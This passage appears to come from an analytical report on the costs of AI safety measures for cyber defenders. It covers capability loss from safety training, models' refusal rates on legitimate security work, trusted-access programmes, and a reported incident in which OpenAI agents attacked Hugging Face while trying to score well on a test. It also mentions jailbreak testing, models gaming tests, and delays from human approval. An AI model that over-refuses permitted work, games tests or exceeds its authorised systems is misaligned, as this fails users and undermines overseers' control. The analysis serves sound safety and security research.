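For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), then s·r is −3 and s′ is (0, 4). The update no longer moves backwards along r, and it keeps four of its five units of length. Sun and colleagues prove that such a step doesn't harm reasoning, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The guarantee covers only the kind of reasoning in the practice problems, so it doesn't protect a skill missing from them, such as translation.

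After safety training, a seven-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.8% on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, down from 65.5%, while its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Five alternative methods lowered the capability average further, to between 60.0% and 63.5%. The capability average rose slightly in models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

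*SAVeR²* describes this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, which is nearly true of the averages. But the seven-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and a defender who looks for flaws in software needs coding more than general knowledge. The model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%, and reasoning tests don't measure such refusals.

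| Safety training | Model | Average before | Average after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1, 32 billion | 63.4% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1, 32 billion | 63.4% | 56.3% | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8% | 18.5% | 39.3 |
| The same with DGR | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8% | 48.7% | 9.1 |
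| The same with DGR and a small add-on | s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8% | 59.2% | −1.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, GRPO (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 relative, 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.8% | 3.8 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1 relative, 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 0.7 |

The GRPO row partly resolves the question that Huang and colleagues left open. That run used a single reward for safe responses and no special protection for reasoning, yet the score fell by less than four points. The models and tests differ between the papers, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the gap between four points and 39 is too large to ignore. The step in SAVeR² that removes conflicts also made only a modest difference. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

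A small loss of capability often remained in older work too. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues compared several remedies for the losses from training on human feedback. Merging the models from before and after that training worked best, but it still left a slight loss.

Test points have to be converted, if only roughly, before they can go into the formula for lag. Suppose that the model can tell when it has failed and that one retry in ten succeeds. To win back 0.7 points, it would need extra attempts equal to 7% of its tasks, which is a 7% tax, or about two weeks of lag when computing power grows 4.6-fold a year. To win back DGR's 9.1 points, the tax would be 91% and the lag about five months. The retry rate is invented, but the example shows how much a defender could gain from better safety training.

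### When reasoning training erodes safety

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions. After reasoning training, the rates for the three models were 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%, and models that scored higher on GPQA gave more harmful answers. Some of the later safety training therefore only repaired damage that the reasoning training had done, so part of the alignment tax came from that repair.

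Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, using Qwen3, a family of models whose users can switch written reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes tested. Differences in training can't explain this, because the parameters stay the same. The share rose most in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8%. In the largest model, with eight billion parameters, it rose from 18.3% to 20.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Counting harmful content in the reasoning as well made the increase larger at every size.

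They found the same pattern in OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. On one safety test, the base model was unsafe 39.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the final version trained for reasoning and 3.9% for the final version trained to follow instructions. The two final versions had different training data and goals, however, so reasoning itself may not explain the reasoning version's higher rate. Other versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, had unsafe rates ranging from 10.3% when trained to follow instructions to 55.7% when trained for general problem-solving.

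Reasoning models can also be unusually safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. A model can reason about how to help with a request or about whether it should, and which it does probably depends on what its developer trained it to reason about.

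Restoring a model's safety can reduce its capability only slightly. VibeThinker-3B is a small model with strong mathematics and weak safety. At each training step, Latif and colleagues made 30 slightly altered copies of it, scored their answers to 30 harmful and harmless requests, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the best copies, with a penalty for straying from the original parameters. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, which is close to the 10.5% of the Qwen model that VibeThinker was built from and reverses the loss of safety from its reasoning training. On 200 mathematics problems, it got one fewer right (92.5% instead of 93.0%). This was a single training run with only one test of capability, and the researchers didn't test whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. A developer that keeps adding reasoning training may also have to repeat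 the repair at each stage.

### The case for a negative tax

The main argument for a negative alignment tax is that an aligned model should be better at its job. It works on the problem its user meant. It flags its doubtful answers, so the user can check those and rely on the rest. When it repairs a program, it fixes the fault instead of finding a trick to pass the tests. The InstructGPT results support this argument. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and raters preferred it to a model a hundred times its size.

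Ordinary benchmarks can miss these gains or even count them as losses. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that knows 60 of the answers will score about 70 if it guesses the rest, and 60 if it admits that it doesn't know them. The ten-point difference looks like an alignment tax, but the guessing model also gives its user about 30 wrong answers that look just like the right ones. If each wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, the honest model is more useful. For a security team, one false report that a system is clean can easily outweigh many correct reports. A model that cheats on coding tests likewise gets an undeserved advantage.

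In late 2026, some of the most capable models still guess often when they don't know a fact, and developers still struggle to stop models from gaming their tests. If honesty were always profitable, competition should have produced more honest models by now. This doesn't refute the argument that honesty is profitable, because a more honest version of the same model might be more useful still. But these models score very well, which shows that a developer can build a highly capable system without solving either problem, and that training and benchmarks still reward some of the behaviour users would pay to avoid.

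The argument has a bigger weakness when the opponent is a criminal, because criminals want a helpful model too. A negative tax of this kind strengthens both sides and hardly changes the gap between them. Criminals skip the training to refuse harmful requests, and InstructGPT had very little of that. The negative tax matters more against a misaligned AI or a reckless developer, where the opposing system may mislead the people who run it.

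### Missing comparisons at the frontier

Most of these experiments add safety training to a small open-weight model that someone else has finished, often for a few minutes. The DirectRefusal run on the larger s1.1 model took ten minutes on eight chips. The leading developers train for capability and safety together, over a much longer period, and can adjust the mixture whenever a score drops. Their capability losses are probably closer to SAVeR²'s than to DirectRefusal's, and could well be smaller. This is an inference, because they seldom publish capability scores for models that differ only in safety training.

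Anthropic has models that would make this comparison possible. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes several "helpful-only" versions built without safeguards or training against harm. Anthropic tested these alongside the normal versions during development to track abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Comparing the two kinds would isolate the effect of the part of safety training that criminals skip, since both have learned to be helpful.

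The tests that Anthropic has described are meant instead to judge how dangerous a model is. In one, Anthropic asked both versions of the later Claude Opus 5 to run a campaign to influence public opinion. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself, and the fully trained version refused. Because a refusal doesn't show how well the model would have done, the test can't show a performance tax. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Claude Mythos 5.1.

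To measure the tax, a developer would have to give the safety-trained and helpful-only versions work that neither refuses, such as fixing ordinary software or solving mathematics problems, and publish both sets of scores. The helpful-only version would still be an imperfect baseline, because training a model to comply with everything can make it flatter users and behave inconsistently, which would make the tax look smaller than it is.

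## Do refusals and filters hold back defenders more than attackers?

Safety training may make a model slightly worse at a task, but a refusal gives the user no help with it at all. Security teams are especially likely to be refused because they have to examine attacks to stop them, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Safeguards block a good deal of legitimate defensive work, but they put defenders behind mainly when the attacker has an unrestricted model and the defender has nothing comparable to switch to. If developers lift the safeguards only for defenders they have vetted, the safeguards can put defenders ahead.

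The filters that block risky requests are often separate AI systems called classifiers, and developers can easily switch them off for a chosen customer. Removing a trained refusal requires more training, so the customer needs a different version of the model.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on blocked defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024.

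| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack-related word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. It had the highest refusal rate of any task, even though it is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work.

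The models refused requests with attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times as often as other requests. Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by searching for eleven such words, so the requests containing them may also have asked for riskier things, although they describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. The published percentages imply that about 120 requests contained one of the words, and that these produced only about 36 of the 291 refusals.

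The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning rated the refused one as more likely to have been refused 83% of the time. A program that used only the attack-related words and the statements of authorization did so 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models therefore seem to have reacted more to a request's general resemblance to an attack than to particular words. The type of task was also a poor predictor, which suggests that few requests belonged to the categories with the highest refusal rates.

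Surprisingly, saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) seemed to make a refusal more likely. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote such requests to remove the claim of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the claim may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims attackers make.

This result is less certain than it looks. Only about 130 requests counted as containing a statement of authorization, so the rewriting removed about 11 refusals. Language models sometimes answer a question they have just refused, and the researchers don't report a comparison in which they repeated the requests unchanged. Their search also counted words such as "pentest" and "defender" as signs of authorization, so a question about Microsoft's antivirus program, Windows Defender, would probably have qualified. The study's most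 striking rate, 50% for requests with both an attack-related word and a statement of authorization, is based on about ten requests.

The refusal rates are probably too high for some tasks. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". If a student asked about a suspicious file and the model correctly called it potentially malicious, the program would have recorded a refusal, which could inflate the figure for malware analysis. In a check of 200 answers, the program found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%, and Campbell and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds. The paper also counts deflections and vague answers as refusals, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, not including poor answers.

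Some refusals were reasonable. For a competition try-out, one student wanted a tool that would test default passwords on every web application on a network. The request doesn't show whether the student owns that network.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study on newer ones. Since 2024, developers have added classifiers and started programmes that exempt vetted users, so the study is poor evidence of today's rates, which could be higher or lower. It is still good evidence that safeguards can catch ordinary defensive work. It has no data on requests from the competition's attackers, so it can't show whether refusals hurt defenders more than attackers.

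Refusal rates also depend heavily on the developer. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a false refusal rate for cybersecurity, the share of borderline but harmless requests that a model refuses. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama refused 70% of these requests, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Safeguards therefore don't have to cause a high false refusal rate.

### Refusals by current models

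Defenders were still complaining about refusals in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. A writer for the security site AppSec Santa asked Claude how a worm aimed at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stole credentials, and a classifier blocked the question. The programmer Willison (2026) complained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't proofread that article, and used a weaker model instead. Anecdotes like these can't establish how often models refuse defenders, but neither writer was asking for help in carrying out an attack.

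OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed much riskier requests, which asked for advanced attack techniques such as getting past a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with its outer filters removed for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained further to be more permissive, completed 95.0%.

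OpenAI chose these requests from the dangerous end of security work, so the figures don't mean that defenders have 98% of their work refused. One published example is a request for a program to decrypt a web browser's stored cookies, and most defenders seldom need anything like that. But the test shows that removing only the filters can make little difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training alone made it refuse nearly all of these requests.

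Permissive training doesn't always improve results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but it was worse at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender whose requests are rarely refused may be better off with the ordinary model.

### The Hugging Face incident from the defenders' side

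The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of safeguards hindering defenders during a real emergency. A system of AI agents broke in on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut it out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort through security data, and the signals it picked out revealed the break-in. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the order of the attack, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

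Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading models hosted by other companies. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and code. The company didn't name the providers. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

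The reduction from days to hours is relative to the usual way of investigating, so it doesn't measure how much the refusals hindered the investigation. For that we would need to know how long the switch took and how much better a hosted model would have done, and Hugging Face gives neither figure. GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough for this job. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though behind the leading American models.

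Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was behind the attack, but noted that no usage policy bound the attacker while safeguards blocked its investigators. Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals. So the attack came from stronger models with few refusals, while the defenders had to fall back on a weaker one.

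Willison concluded that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. Hugging Face was more cautious, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. The caution seems right, because although safeguards delayed the investigators, the attack came from models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced.

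### Who has an alternative

Safeguards on hosted models also stop attackers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tested the model on offensive cyber tasks with its classifiers set to block, and the model made no progress on any task. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

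Determined attackers will do more than copy public tricks. Outsiders in a programme that paid them to find weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours on attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out entirely. It aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

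An attacker blocked by these safeguards can download an open-weight model instead. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that includes CAISI, says GLM-5.2 may be harder to attack with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking, according to Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security.

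So the fair comparison is between what defenders and attackers can each still use when a hosted model refuses. The table below assumes that the open-weight model is 6–7 months behind the hosted one, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the best models of each kind. It covers only tasks that the safeguards are meant to block, and leaves out every other disadvantage on either side.

| Situation | Defender uses | Criminal uses | Defender's position |
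|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Hosted model | Hosted model | Level |
| Safeguards stop both | Open-weight model | Open-weight model | Level |
| Safeguards stop both, and the defender has no other model | No AI | Open-weight model | Behind |
| The criminal gets past the safeguards | Open-weight model | Hosted model | 6–7 months behind |
| Safeguards stop the criminal, and the defender is exempt | Hosted model | Open-weight model | 6–7 months ahead |

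Removing all safeguards wouldn't give defenders a lead, because criminals would get the better model too. If safeguards stop both sides equally and both have the same fallback, such as an open-weight model, neither gains. Defenders lose when they can't run a fallback, or when only the attacker gets past the safeguards. If a defender has an open-weight model ready, the loss from refusals can't be much larger than the gap between that model and the hosted one.

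Attackers usually find it easier to switch models. They can choose a model and test it before they attack, while a defender who hasn't prepared has to find one during the attack. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to GuidePoint Security, so it needs far more powerful machines than an ordinary office has. Hugging Face is unusually well placed because its business is working with open-weight models. A reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model, and nobody gave a tested answer. Depending on foreign models may also be awkward for some defenders. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese model helped an American company deal with an attack by an American one.

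Defenders have an advantage on tasks that the safeguards don't block. They can get a lot done by reviewing code, repairing known flaws and sorting alerts, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says its generally available models do all of this without special permission. A criminal eventually needs a working attack, which the classifiers are meant to stop. The better the classifiers separate this defensive work from attacks, the more they favour defenders. However, attackers can try to provoke refusals so that a defender's model stops helping when it is needed.

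### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can relax refusals for some users and keep them for others, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has the full safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of them in Mythos 5, which it released first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are also one model with different safeguards.

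When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Because the two models differ only in their safeguards, this is as close as a public product comes to a controlled comparison, and it shows no loss of performance for most users.

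The average doesn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt security teams. If security work made up 3% of all sessions and the classifiers interrupted every security session, the overall figure could still be below 5%. Anthropic also said it deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. But a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer from a capable model, and so loses only the difference between the two models, which is much smaller than the loss from getting no answer.

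OpenAI started with a similar approach and then added models with different training. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a demonstration attack on a published software flaw. A defender could use such an attack to check that a repair works. With the ordinary GPT-5.5, the request was either flagged or answered with safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the demonstration and tested it. It still refused to run the attack against a live website, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to.

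### The terms of trusted access

Both companies now run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's programme has had three levels since October 2026. OpenAI's, called Daybreak, has two.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Two days |
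| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None set |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | None published |
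| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | None published |

Applicants must prove their identity and secure their accounts. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and may ask for a live photograph. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they also need background checks on staff and controls on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, but meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

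Approved users still face some restrictions. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level, and its biology safeguards stay in place. It also warns that models may still refuse permitted security work. On an earlier version of the programme's page, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

Daybreak Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. In November 2026 its members had fewer refusals with GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra kept their standard safeguards. OpenAI reduced refusals on those three models only for organisations with Daybreak Red. Blue members therefore had to choose between a newer model and an older one that refused less. For the blocked tasks, this works like a time-to-deployment tax that lasts until OpenAI extends Blue to the newer models. OpenAI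 was working on this for Astra.

### Applying during an attack

Trusted access helps only if the defender has it when the attack comes. Anthropic's fastest target is two days, which is as long as the intruder was inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff needed only hours for their analysis once they had a working model. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud service wait longer, getting it about five business days after approval, according to Anthropic.

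According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, an organisation applies by filling in a form and verifying its business with an outside company. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and sets up the account, and the organisation's administrator has to turn on access. That last step takes effect in about 10 to 15 minutes, but OpenAI gives no time for the earlier ones. Hugging Face entered the programme by another route, as OpenAI brought it in after the incident, according to SecurityBrief US.

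An organisation can avoid most of this delay by applying before anything goes wrong. Many small organisations won't, because they have never heard of the programmes or have no security staff to fill in the forms. Developers could also offer emergency access to known organisations, but that would give criminals a reason to invent emergencies. Rushed identity checks on strangers are likely to let in more criminals and turn away more legitimate applicants.

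### Small organisations

Small defenders, including individuals and volunteers who maintain open-source programs, can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. But every applicant needs a paid plan, and subscribers on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can use Mythos models only if they buy extra credits. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that the approval requirement and the price together widen the gap between organisations with strong security and those without.

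Developers can get around this by giving people the results of a powerful model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code, lists the flaws and suggests repairs. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. Because the customer never controls the model, a criminal customer gains much less from it, and Anthropic can offer the service to far more people. At launch, though, only customers on its Enterprise plans could use the service.

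Small organisations can also hire a security company that has access. Anthropic allows this if it has separately approved the service, which takes about a week, and if only the security company's staff operate the model. OpenAI forbids members from using ordinary Daybreak access for clients, but lets partners build its models into their services. Axios reports that these partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. A hospital without its own specialists may get more from such a company than from direct access to a less restricted model.

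Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This funding makes cost less of an obstacle, but a small water company may still have no one with time to use the model.

### Leaks and loss of control

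Each additional approved user is another person whose access a criminal might steal. As an invented example, suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an account fall into criminal hands, independently of the others. With 100 organisations, the chance of at least one such theft in a year is about 10%. With 1,000, it is 63%. A developer may therefore want to admit defenders slowly even if nearly all of them are careful.

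A stolen account does less damage than a stolen model. The developer can watch how the thief uses the account and close it, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied its parameters. This is why the programmes require security keys and frequent credential changes, and why Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep records of what they do. Record-keeping is a drawback for defenders who handle confidential material, and some of them may prefer to run a weaker model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it had no other choice.

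Reduced safeguards can also lead to harm that nobody intends. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, and a defender's agent with similarly few refusals could go beyond the systems it has permission to examine. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It recommends that Daybreak members run them in isolated environments and use a separate check on actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced in November 2026, to stay within the limits that researchers set. Defenders who switch to a model with fewer refusals may therefore have to spend some of the effort they save on supervising it.

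### Judging requests by content

Better rules about what to refuse would also help people who have no special access. Campbell and colleagues want models to use more of the conversation to judge what a user is trying to do, instead of reacting to language that resembles an attack. They also want developers to train models on examples of mistaken refusals. But anyone can claim a good intention, and a model that believed every such claim would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues therefore propose that the model receive authorization from the surrounding system rather than from what the user types. Trusted access already works roughly like this, because the developer checks the user and attaches the permission to the account.

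Under a content-based rule, the developer weighs what an answer would enable anyone to do against its use to defenders, without having to judge the asker's intent. An explanation of what an intruder did, based on the intruder's own commands, usually gives a new attacker less than a finished exploit would. Hugging Face's log analysis and the question about the worm would probably have passed. Requests for help hardening a system would pass too, even if they were full of alarming words.

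Such a rule would still make mistakes. A criminal might ask for an analysis of their own malware to learn how defenders would detect it. Someone can also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, so the developer would have to judge the whole conversation, and perhaps several. The content of a request can't distinguish attackers from defenders when both need the same thing. A demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real works just as well for a criminal whose target hasn't fixed it, so in that case the developer has to know who is asking.

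## What do human oversight and restricted training cost?

A defender with a capable model still has to decide what the model may do without approval. The model can act in seconds, but a person needs minutes to approve the action, and an attacker can use the delay. Developers also give up some capability when they leave dangerous material out of training or choose training methods that make a model easier to supervise.

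### Waiting for approval

Suppose a defender's AI takes 17,000 actions during an incident, roughly the number of events in the log of the attack on Hugging Face. It consults a person on 5% of them, and each decision takes five minutes. That makes 850 decisions, or about 71 hours of work for one reviewer, whereas the intruder was inside Hugging Face for two days.

The general sum is

hours = actions × share needing approval × minutes per decision ÷ (60 × number of reviewers)

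The 5% and the five minutes are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them.

| Share needing approval | Minutes per decision | Reviewers | Time to clear all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 71 hours |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 18 hours |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 3.5 hours |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 12 days |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 59 days |

Requesting human approval for a fifth as many actions saves as much time as making each decision five times faster. Requesting fewer approvals is usually better if the defender can tell which actions are risky, because a reviewer with one minute per decision can't check much.

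If the actions don't depend on one another, the AI can carry on with the other 95% while its requests wait, so the defence doesn't have to stop for 71 hours. If 850 requests arrive evenly over two days, about 18 come in each hour, and one reviewer can decide 12. After two days 274 requests are still waiting, and the reviewer needs another 23 hours to clear them. Two reviewers can decide 24 an hour, so they keep up except when many requests arrive at once.

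Extra reviewers don't help when each decision depends on the one before. An AI tracing an intruder from machine to machine may need permission to search one machine before it knows which to search next. If a quarter of the 850 decisions form such a chain, they take almost 18 hours, even with a reviewer always on duty. If the office is closed, the delay is longer. A request made at midnight can wait eight hours for an office that opens at eight.

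A three-day delay barely changes the result of the lag formula, which is measured in months. People who compare only models will therefore tend to overlook the delay from approval, even where it decides who wins an incident.

### Approving less, or approving later

Defenders can approve some actions in advance. A hospital might let its AI disconnect any office laptop that starts encrypting files, or cancel any password that turns up in a leak, without waiting for a person to approve it. But because nobody reviews each case first, the AI will sometimes disconnect a laptop that was only making a backup. An attacker who works out the rule may also be able to trigger it to disrupt the hospital.

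Another option is to let the AI act at once and have people check afterwards. There are just as many actions to review, but the defence no longer waits for the reviewers, and they can check a sample. Checking one in ten of the 850 actions takes about seven hours. If the AI made the same kind of mistake 20 times, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it made a mistake only once, the reviewers will probably miss it. They also can't prevent the damage from the mistakes they find, only repair it, because the AI has already acted.

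Late review is easier to accept when staff can reverse what the AI did. For example, the AI can lock an account instead of deleting it, or move a suspicious file to a sealed folder. Reversible measures tend to be weaker, because an intruder who still controls an administrator's account may be able to reverse them too. Reversing a measure also doesn't always undo its effects. A hospital can reconnect a scanner after an hour, but patients will already have missed their appointments.

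Together, these methods can remove most of the delay. Suppose the defender pre-authorises 700 of the 850 actions and lets the AI take another 120 in a reversible form, with review afterwards. The remaining 30 decisions take one reviewer two and a half hours. These 30 should be the drastic ones, such as wiping a database or shutting down a power plant's control system.

### What review prevents

A defensive AI can do serious damage by mistake, such as taking down a working server, deleting evidence investigators need, or entering systems without permission. Defenders have to avoid such damage, which attackers seldom care about, so a reviewer who catches these errors improves the defence even though the review slows it down.

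Asking first is worthwhile when

chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm of the error > minutes of delay × damage per minute

Take an action that has a 2% chance of being wrong and would then cost $100,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review saves $1,600 on average. When the intruder is doing $200 of damage a minute, a five-minute wait costs $1,000, so the AI should ask. When the intruder is copying patient records and each minute costs $1,000, the wait costs $5,000 and the AI should go ahead. (The sum leaves out the reviewer's pay and any good actions the reviewer wrongly stops.)

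The 80% is likely to fall under pressure. Someone who has approved 300 correct requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. If a defender asks for approval too often, the reviews could therefore still cause most of the delay while providing little protection.

### Oversight of faster AI

Human review takes a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If an AI takes ten hours to do a task and a person takes one hour to check the result, checking adds 10% to the time. If a faster AI does the same task in one hour and the check still takes an hour, checking adds 100%.

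Human oversight can also slow AI research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers are too uncertain about alignment to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, without human oversight. If people have to check each generation before it helps build the next, the delay repeats every time and the alignment tax compounds. Developers can reduce this tax by letting AI do part of the checking, but then they need good reason to trust that AI.

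### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers' training text includes material that could help someone build a weapon. They can train the finished model to refuse questions about this material, or remove it before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removal by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. The filter targeted biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon maker would need to know.

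To filter the training data, the researchers used another language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. In the weak version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them.

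The filtering classifier used only about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. Under the lag formula, that equals a two-day lag if computing power grows 4.6-fold a year. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia chips.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability when they tested common sense, reading, 53 academic subjects outside biology, and school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with what the filter targets. That is reasonable for measuring side effects, but a biodefence team would notice the loss in virology. The filter targets knowledge such as how flu viruses mutate as they spread among mammals and which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. People need this knowledge to design vaccines or judge how dangerous a new strain is.

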